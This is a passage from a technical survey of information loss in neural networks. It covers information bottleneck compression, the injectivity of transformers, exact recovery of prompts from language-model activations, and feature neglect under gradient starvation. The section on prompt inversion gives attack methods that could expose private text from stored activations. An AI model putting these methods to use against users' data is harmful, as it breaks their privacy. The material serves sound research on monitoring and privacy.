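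### Networks that really lose information

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes mutual information neither constant nor infinite. The noise blurs small differences between activations before the next layer receives them. Moderate noise hardly affected performance. A network classifying handwritten digits averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

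They illustrate the effect with a single noisy tanh neuron whose input can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Only 3 belongs to the second class. If the four inputs are equally likely and their outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the output identifies the input and carries 2 bits of information about it. Suppose training then pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable. The output now shows only whether the input was 3, so it carries 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

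In full networks with noise, information about the input fell during training in some cases but not in others. In both, the amount of information tracked how tightly the activations clustered. Activations also cluster by class in ordinary networks without noise, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate measures this clustering. The 2017 experiment therefore detected real clustering, not a loss of information. In a noiseless tanh network, the activations in a tight cluster still differ slightly, so the network retains the information even though a probe may be unable to read it.

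Lorenzen and colleagues instead rounded each neuron's output during training to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and passed the rounded value to the next layer. They could therefore compute mutual information exactly, and any fall in it meant that the network had erased information. They trained networks on the 12-digit problem with both activation functions. Every layer showed a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in every experiment, perhaps because more of its probabilities round to 0 or 1 as a network becomes confident. The last hidden layer also compressed in the tanh networks, but no hidden layer compressed in the ReLU networks.

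Both sides were partly right. Compression can occur without any measurement error, but it depends on the activation function and happens mostly near the output. It also depends on the number of neurons per layer. Networks with wide layers lost no information even at low precision, because they had so many possible combinations of values that different inputs rarely shared one. Large modern networks have far wider layers than the one in the 2017 experiment, which is some reason to doubt that ordinary training makes them forget much of their input.

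### What an image network lost

Binning is not practical for photographs, so Darlow and Storkey measured information by trying to reconstruct the input. They trained a ResNet to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. At several points in training, they froze it and trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, to recover the photograph from one layer's activations. The better the predictions, the more information the layer must hold, so the score gives a lower bound on I(X;T). This bound is the usable information, as defined earlier, for one powerful class of reader.

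This bound rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs and then fell until training ended at epoch 200. It fell by about 385 bits per image at the output of the second of the network's three stages, 173 bits at the output of the third and 97 bits after the final averaging step. For scale, a PixelCNN++ with no access to the ResNet needed about 11,000 bits to describe an image.

The reconstructions suggest some of what the network discarded. When the researchers generated several images from the same activation late in training, one set all showed a truck, but in different colours, and another showed horses against different backgrounds. Ten epochs into training, the reconstructions had still preserved the background colour. Bottleneck theory predicts the loss of such details, since colour rarely determines the class. But the network also kept some irrelevant detail, such as the trees behind one truck.

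The number of bits was a poor guide to what the network had lost. It fell most at the second stage, yet the reconstructions from that stage differed from the originals mainly in overall hue. After the third stage, an untrained network with random weights held more information than the trained one, but its reconstructions resembled the objects less closely.

Darlow and Storkey also trained a network to reproduce its input. Every detail matters for that task, yet the measured information still fell after an early peak. They suggest that the network may have discarded some information to make the rest easier to decode. Alternatively, the information may have remained in a form that PixelCNN++ could not use. The researchers stopped training the PixelCNN++ models after about 15 days of computation each, while the models were still improving. The results therefore show that some details became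 harder to recover, but not that the network had erased them.

### Redefining compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed what the theory counts as complexity. Their *generalized information bottleneck* is based on *synergy*, which is information that several inputs provide together but not separately, as two coin tosses do about their XOR. They argue that functions which combine their inputs synergistically generalise better, and they measure complexity as

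(1/2N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)]

Here Xᵢ is one of N input features, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q is the network's prediction, reweighted to emphasise correct answers. Complexity is low when neither a single feature nor the remaining features can account for the prediction.

With this measure and binned estimates, small networks showed a compression phase for all five activation functions tested, including ReLU. With the standard measure, only tanh networks showed one. Westphal and colleagues also report compression in ResNets, after reducing each image to 50 numbers.

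But this measure can fall without the network losing information. If the input is two fair coin tosses, a and b, a network that correctly outputs a has a complexity of half a bit, while one that correctly outputs a XOR b has a complexity of zero. Yet both outputs carry exactly 1 bit about the input. The measure also compares the input with the network's predictions rather than its hidden layers, so it cannot show what a monitor could read from a hidden layer.

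The results also depend on the estimator. Westphal and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other mutual information estimators and describe the results as consistent. But with both alternatives, neither the standard measure nor the new one gave interpretable results for ResNets. With one of them, the standard measure also frequently showed compression across activation functions.

### Language model training as lossy compression

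The largest test of the two-phase theory so far is on language models. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, much as an MP3 file drops sounds that people can't hear. They studied the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They ran these copies on 10,000 samples from C4, a broad crawl of the web, using up to 512 tokens of each.

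Dividing thousands of neurons into bins would take too much memory, so they used a *soft-entropy estimator*, which works as follows:

1. Rescale each token's activation to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Pick 100 random reference directions.
3. Compute the cosine between the activation and each reference direction, and convert the 100 cosines into probabilities that sum to 1. Directions closer to the activation get higher probabilities.
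4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and take the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over layers. This gives H(Z), where Z stands for the activations.
5. Repeat step 4 for only the tokens with a given label, such as every occurrence of "the". Average over labels, weighted by how common each one is, and subtract the result from H(Z). This gives I(X;Z).

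Like binning, the estimator measures how far apart the activations are. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common words, "cat" and "dog". If "cat" always gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two directions and "dog" gets 0.1 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.53 bits. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "dog", the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases because the two words still have different activations.

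Ideally, X would be the entire text up to the current token and Y everything after it. Most long passages occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues used short sequences called n-grams instead. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram level, X also includes the previous token and Y covers the next two. They went up to four tokens on each side, but the four-token estimates were noisy.

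Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) *complexity* and I(Y;Z) *expressivity*, and use the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) to score how close a model's compression is to optimal. They treat a ratio of 1 as the best possible. They could not compute the true trade-off curve for natural language, so they assumed a straight line on which each bit about the past yields one bit about the future.

They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true limit, because the next token is rarely certain. They justify the line with the data processing inequality, which also requires X to contain everything the activation depends on. An X of only four tokens does not, so a model could in principle exceed a ratio of 1. The ratio is better suited to comparing models than to showing that any of them is optimal.

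### What the language models showed

In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose early in training. Then, as the loss levelled off, complexity fell and the ratio moved towards 1. At the token level, the model kept its expressivity while complexity fell. With three or four tokens of context, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that both fell because the text before a given point is so similar to the text after it that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. The two phases also appeared with other text and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

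The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model's ratio oscillated after the early rise and moved slowly away from 1. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to compress a given amount of data. The SmolLM2 family of small models fits this explanation, since its largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach the line. The pattern was reversed in the Pythia family, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models had seen less than a tenth as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, so size may matter mainly in relation to the amount of training data.

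Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They also measured *preference information*, which is how well a model's activations distinguish answers that human raters preferred from those they rejected.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
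| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio, I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The activations of better models thus tended to depend less on the exact current token and to hold a larger share of information about the tokens just before it. The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (a correlation of 0.07), but preference information did (0.39). These correlations do not show that compression causes good performance, because models in the same family share data and training methods, and better data or methods could improve both the ratio and the benchmark scores.

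### What the estimator misses

Because the first step rescales every activation to length 1, the estimator cannot detect anything that a model encodes only in an activation's length. It can also miss differences in direction. Activations in the largest OLMo2 model have 5,120 dimensions, but the 100 reference directions span at most 100, so two activations that differ only in how they point within the remaining dimensions get identical scores. Large differences will usually show up along some of the reference directions, but a faint feature may not.

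The estimate also cannot exceed 6.6 bits per layer, because it uses only 100 reference directions. The highest token-level complexity among the finished models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit, whereas identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits. A linear probe might well identify tokens that the estimator barely separates.

For monitoring, the most serious gap may be the short context of the n-gram labels, which cover at most the last four tokens. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack, the labels can't show whether the model still represents this 200 tokens later. A fall in complexity doesn't imply that such information is disappearing, either. Conklin and colleagues compared some models before and after the later training that makes them better assistants, and found that preference information could rise while complexity barely changed.

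Only experiments with noisy or rounded activations have shown that compression during training erases information, and the effect depended on the activation function and layer size. In other networks, "compression" has meant that activations moved closer together relative to the width of a bin or the spread of a soft assignment, or that the input became harder for a decoder to reconstruct. These changes can prevent a weak probe from reading a detail, and later noise or rounding could then erase it. But a falling curve on the information plane is not evidence that a stronger monitor would fail to recover the detail.

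## How much of the input can be reconstructed from activations?

Recovering a detail from a network's activations is the surest way to show that the network kept it. Researchers have recovered whole prompts, word for word, from the activations of a single layer of a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) presents one of the recovery methods and proves that, in exact arithmetic, two different prompts practically never produce the same activation. Ordinary image networks seem to lose much more, although part of that impression comes from how researchers measure them.

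### Why different prompts get different activations

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. The parts of a transformer are not injective on their own. For instance, its normalisation step gives nearly the same result for a vector and for that vector doubled. But a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only a finite number of prompts, and two of them would give identical activations only if their vectors happened to become exactly equal at such a step.

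The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, and concerns the last token's activation in the final layer. It makes three further assumptions:

- Every component is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify. ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
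- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the whole dataset or on batches.

For two different prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the model has weights θ. Because D is analytic, either it is zero for every θ, or the values of θ where it is zero have no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one θ that separates the prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they choose weights that pass the last token's initial vector straight through. If the prompts differ only earlier, they choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activations. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts,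 the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. The factor by which a step stretches or shrinks volume is also an analytic function of the weights, and it isn't zero everywhere. A step therefore can't move a set of weights that has volume into the set of collisions, which has none.

Someone would have to engineer an exception, such as a model in which two tokens have exactly the same initial vector. The proof's assumptions about how companies build models are a more serious limit. Nikolaou and colleagues found analytic activation functions in all 18 language models they checked, but some of those models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, also send each token to only a few of many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly as the weights change, so the proof as it stands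 does not cover it. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, which are both common for large models.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They ran six language models on 100,000 passages of web text, code and Wikipedia articles, and compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions at any layer. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. They then took ten prompts with especially close neighbours and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343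 billion pairs and no collisions.

The distances between activations for different prompts grew with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues took as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. Von Strauss's measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen models suggest instead that the distances grew because activation vectors get longer with depth. After correcting for vector length, the separation was roughly the same at every layer.

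Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and added the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to each. The predicted next word was always "dog", but the closest two activations in Llama's final layer were still 6.2 apart, so the last token's activation depended on the earlier passage even though the predicted word did not. The full list of next-token probabilities may also depend on the passage, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to those probabilities.

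### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Each activation belongs to only one prompt, but that prompt is hard to find by brute force. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, avoids this search by using one layer's activations at every position, not just the last.

In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on each candidate token in turn until the result matches the observed activation. It then fixes that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs at most one million trials. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

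SipIt recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, including ten made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights had been rounded to four bits. For these models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as the text itself.

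These results are weaker evidence about any single activation. At each step SipIt already has the earlier tokens and only has to identify one more, so its success does not show that a monitor, or anyone else, could extract the whole prompt from the last activation alone. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

### Recovery with a continuous search

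SipIt tests real tokens throughout its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tries a different search on the final layer of GPT-2 Small. For each position, the method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's activation is close to the observed one. It tests real tokens only after this step, running the model on the nearest ones in turn and accepting the first that reproduces the activation. If none does, it uses the nearest.

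| Maximum gradient steps per token | Maximum candidates per token | Source of 10-token prompts | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last improvement to the larger number of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and in a separate test, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% of prompts. Ten thousand candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the best setting comes fairly close to trying every token.

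SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts, while the newer method recovered 96 at its best setting, so the newer method's failures came from its search and not from missing information. SipIt was also about 47 times faster. The newer method's most common errors were on words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose initial vectors lie so close together that a slight error in the search leads to a neighbouring token. It more reliably recovered names, technical terms and numbers, which have fewer close neighbours. This is a problem for privacy because names and passwords are usually more sensitive than common words.

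An attacker using this method could also tell whether a recovered prompt was correct without seeing the original. A correct token reproduces the observed activation almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a much larger error that carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total error differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries.

### An image classifier that keeps everything

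*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed that an image network can classify well without discarding irrelevant detail. Researchers had long believed that gradually discarding this detail was why such networks classify well. Jacobsen et al. built a network whose layers can all be run backwards, and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

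c = b and d = a + F(b)

Each i-RevNet block takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs c = b and d = a + F(b). Because b passes through unchanged, the inputs can be recovered as b = c and a = d − F(c), even if F itself loses information. Ordinary networks shrink the image as they go, often by keeping only the largest value in each small area. i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into extra channels, which reduces the height and width without dropping any numbers. It loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions and computes a score for each category.

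An invertible network with 181 million parameters misclassified 24.7% of test photographs, the same as a standard ResNet with 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters, about the size of the ResNet, misclassified 26.7%. Preserving all the information in the input therefore required either a slightly higher error rate or a much larger network. Running the smaller network backwards reproduced the photographs with a relative error of about 3 parts in a million.

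i-RevNet still brought images of the same category closer together with depth, much as ordinary networks do. In a typical photograph, about 10,000 of 150,528 directions accounted for 97% of the network's sensitivity to small changes. The other directions survived as very small differences in the activations. The exact inverse could use those differences, but a little noise would have been enough to hide many of them.

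### What ordinary convolutional layers lose

Most image networks have no exact inverse, so how much they lose is a matter for measurement. Spiridonov and colleagues, whose reconstruction test the first section introduced, scored each layer by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the input)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to a small patch at every location of an image, and the decoder received only the output at one location.

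In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from close to 1 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose patches are larger than one pixel. It ended higher in the other two, at 0.66 in MobileNetV2 (down from 0.99) and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

ResNet-50 alternates between layers that reduce the number of channels and layers that increase it. The increasing layers scored close to 1 at every depth, so depth is not the main reason scores differ. A better predictor is *effective compression*, the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. This measure counts principal components instead of the numbers in a patch because those numbers often vary together. The table shows four ResNet-50 layers that all take patches of 1,152 numbers and output 128, a nominal ninefold reduction.

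| Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Across the eight networks with enough layers to analyse, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. We can therefore predict fairly well how much information a layer loses from its width and the variety of its inputs, without examining its weights.

To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights and fed it the same patches, both in the nine networks and in four others trained on smaller photographs. Averaged over layers, trained weights scored lower than random ones in ten of the 13 networks, and the differences ranged from 0.10 lower to 0.04 higher. Weights trained for reconstruction did better than either in nearly every layer, so the width of a layer explains only part of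 what it loses.

A small average difference can result from larger effects that cancel out. The researchers copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random ones. R² rose in 11 of the 13 networks when they copied the directions that the trained filters respond to. It fell in all 13 when they copied how strongly the filters respond along each direction, and also when they copied how often each unit is active. In ResNet-50, these three changes were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003.

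Training also affects a layer by changing its inputs. The last layer of a VGG16 network had an R² of 0.98 after training on ten categories but 0.75 after training on 100. The gap was almost the same on average across the network when that layer had random weights, which suggests that the inputs caused it. Earlier layers in the ten-category network may already have removed much of the variation, leaving less for the last layer to discard. A high R² in a deep layer therefore does not show that the layer retains the original photograph.

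A layer may also have kept the missing detail even when R² is low, because neighbouring patches overlap and the outputs at nearby locations contain information about the same pixels. Consider a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels that moves a 3 × 3 filter one pixel at a time. It outputs about as many numbers as it receives, but a test that reads one location at a time has only 128 outputs from which to reconstruct a patch of 1,152 inputs, a ninefold compression. A monitor that read the whole layer could recover more.

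R² and mutual information can also differ on which weights keep more of the input. To compute both exactly, Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the inputs of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian and added noise to the outputs. In three of the layers, the trained filters kept less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits compared with 261. Yet in two of those three, the trained filters reconstructed the input better when noise was low. They kept more of the high-variance directions and less of the many low-variance ones.

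### When different activations become indistinguishable

As the previous section described, training can move activations closer together while still giving every input a distinct activation. Noise then makes the inputs harder to tell apart. Suppose two equally likely prompts have activations 6 units apart, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The best possible reader confuses them about 0.14% of the time. If training moves them to 1 unit apart, its error rate rises to 31%.

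Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still in the activations. This is true if the probe reads exact activations and their theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could find the information, or that any probe could once the activations are noisy or rounded.

Rounding can make different prompts indistinguishable even inside the model. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain different prompts can have arbitrarily similar last-token activations, and that low-precision arithmetic makes the problem worse. For example, suppose part of a model averages over a prompt of ones and a single zero. The average is 0.9901 with 100 ones and 0.9902 with 101. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores numbers just below 1 in steps of 1/256,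 so both averages become 0.9883. If nothing else in the activation records the difference, the model must respond to both prompts in the same way. Barbero and colleagues link this to errors in counting and copying. Their result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees some distance between the activations of any two prompts of limited length but puts no lower bound on it.

How often this happens to realistic prompts depends on the precision. Von Strauss found no collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or when rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits made a small number collide, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest prompts to tell apart also moved closer together as prompts became longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights does not by itself restrict the activations to a few possible values.

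Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and saw no steady change in separation during training. This can be consistent with the falling complexity that Conklin and colleagues measured in the larger OLMo2 models, because typical activations can cluster without the closest ones colliding. Von Strauss tracked the prompts that were hardest to separate, while Conklin and colleagues' soft-entropy estimate reflects how all the activations are spread out.

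When prompts are long enough, some different prompts must produce the same activation at the last token. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 4,200 arbitrary tokens, as calculated in the first section. Many current models accept far longer prompts, so they have more possible prompts than possible activations. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, so this does not show that a model gives ordinary documents the same activation. A monitor that reads every position avoids this limit, because each additional token adds another 65,536 bits of activation.

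## Which features does a network neglect when it does not need them?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured whether networks keep individual features, such as an object's colour or shape, which a total number of bits does not show. They made images with known features, trained networks to classify only one of those features, and tested which features a linear probe could still read. The training loss did not penalize the networks for storing information.

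### Shapes, textures and colours

Each image in the main dataset shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random angle and position. In the basic version the three features are independent, so an object's shape does not predict its colour. A second dataset consists of large letters, each made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

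Hermann and Lampinen used two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They also fitted probes to untrained copies with random weights, because even a random network passes on much of its input. A probe on the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet identified colour perfectly. Shape was harder to identify, and texture was the hardest. For the letters, probes on the same layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

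Training made the feature that the network had to classify easier to decode with a probe, unless the probe's accuracy was already perfect. It made the other features harder to decode than in the untrained network, although probes still did better than chance. In AlexNet, these other features were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer, which was the earliest layer tested, and harder to decode in later layers. A monitor for a property that the task doesn't require would therefore have worked best at that convolutional layer.

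A network can also keep an irrelevant feature without letting it affect the output. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) fitted image networks to the choices of 75 people playing a game in which they had to report which way a central bird was facing and ignore the birds around it. The networks seemed to select the relevant information by representing it in directions orthogonal to the irrelevant information, so later layers could use one without the other.

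### When two features give the same answer

Hermann and Lampinen then made two features match perfectly in training, so that every triangle might be red, for example, and either feature was enough to predict the label. In both architectures, colour ended up much easier to read than shape when those two matched, and shape ended up much easier to read than texture when those two matched. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label. The researchers fitted their probes on images in which the features were independent, so a probe for shape couldn't succeed by reading colour.

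In all four cases (two pairs of features in two architectures), the trained network favoured the feature that had been easier to read from it before training. Testing an untrained network could therefore forecast, with little compute, which features it will neglect. But the evidence is only four cases, and the method predicts only the ranking of the features, not how much the neglected one will fade.

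A feature's correlation with the label was a poorer predictor of whether the network would neglect it. When one feature determined the label and another only tended to match it, training usually made the second harder to read, by about the same amount whether the match was weak or fairly strong. In AlexNet, the second feature became slightly easier to read than before training only when it matched the label in 90% of cases.

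A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small five-layer network on 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute. The other half contained a hard feature, the XOR of two inputs, which matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied mainly on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

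Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still recover a single input's value about 80% of the time. If a probe recovers each of two inputs 80% of the time, with independent errors, the XOR computed from its outputs is right only 68% of the time. A property that depends on a combination of inputs can therefore be hard to read even when each input is mostly readable.

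The network probably had not erased the hard feature in the strict sense, because its activation function, unlike ReLU, never maps two different inputs to the same output.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this neglect is *gradient starvation*, in which learning one feature removes the training signal for others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory.

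Suppose a network gives each input a score ŷ, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The usual loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−yŷ)). The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yŷ)), which is small when the score is confidently correct. Training on images where colour and shape both predict the label could then go as follows:

1. All scores start near zero, so every example has a factor of 0.5.
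2. The weights that respond to colour improve fastest, because colour is easier to extract.
3. Colour alone soon raises yŷ to 5 on every example. The factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start.
4. The gradient for shape is a sum over the same examples with the same factors, so it shrinks too, even though the network has hardly learned shape.

Examples where colour points to the wrong label slow this down. If such an example has yŷ = −5, the factor is 0.993, so it still pushes the network to learn something other than colour.

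Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated starvation with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

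Their theory assigns each feature i a strength sᵢ and a final response zᵢ, which measures how much the trained network's output reflects the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2:

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

They proved that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and some examples contain both features. The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. A "feature" here is a mathematical direction, which need not correspond to something like shape or colour.

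*Spectral decoupling* penalizes the square of the network's output scores, ŷ², instead of the size of its weights. This keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradient disappears. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but it also used the digit's shape. The result is optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test environment.

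In natural photographs, too, the strength of a pattern seems to affect whether a network learns to use it. Coarse patterns account for much more of the variation between photographs than fine detail does. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) trained a network on photographs filtered to leave only a band of fine detail. People could not recognise these images, but the network classified about 65% of the ImageNet test set correctly. When they removed the coarse patterns at test time from the input to a network trained on complete photographs, it got only 0.1% right, no better than guessing. That network had not learned to classify by fine detail alone, though it may have used some fine detail in complete photographs and failed on the filtered ones because they were unlike anything in its training.

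### Retraining only the last layer

A network may still represent a feature that its output neglects. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with separate backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the expected background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. An ordinary ResNet-50 did much worse on the other combinations, such as a waterbird on land.

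Kirichenko and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last, which they retrained from scratch on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other datasets, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives the accuracy on each dataset's worst group, which is the combination of label and misleading feature with the lowest accuracy.

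| Task | Misleading feature | Before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points, since the misleading features usually do help.

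The last layer is a linear classifier, so retraining it amounts to fitting a linear probe. Its success means that the activations already contained information about the bird in a readable form. The original network also used this information, though too little. With a plain grey background, it classified at least 93% of birds of either type correctly. So did a network trained without any exceptions, although its accuracy on the worst group was only 38.4% with normal backgrounds.

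The ImageNet weights these networks started from might have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Each image had a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When both halves always matched the label in training, the network relied on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A probe could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of training images were exceptions, the probe classified all three kinds of picture almost as well as possible. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, in which exceptions maintain the gradient for the harder feature.

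The hair-colour task suggests that gradient starvation often affects the last layer more than the representation. Pezeshki and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% by training a whole ResNet-50 with spectral decoupling. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 88.3%, though it needed examples with known gender.

Retraining the last layer can't always restore a neglected feature. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of images. Retraining its last layer on images without useful texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

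### Faint features

A feature can explain little of the variance in a network's activations even when the network needs the feature and computes it correctly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer before the output. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

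Part of the gap came from learning order. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, although the easy feature still dominated. Another part came from the many ways to compute a hard feature. One network might compute XOR from an AND and an OR, while another might detect each valid combination separately. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs as part of that feature.

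A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance, as did features with more possible values.

The simplest feature did not always dominate. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly, but ResNets favoured shape, even though they learned colour first. But in images with three objects and only two classes per feature, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. In small networks, combining dropout with the Adam optimiser could slightly reverse the preference for easy features.

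### Probes can neglect features too

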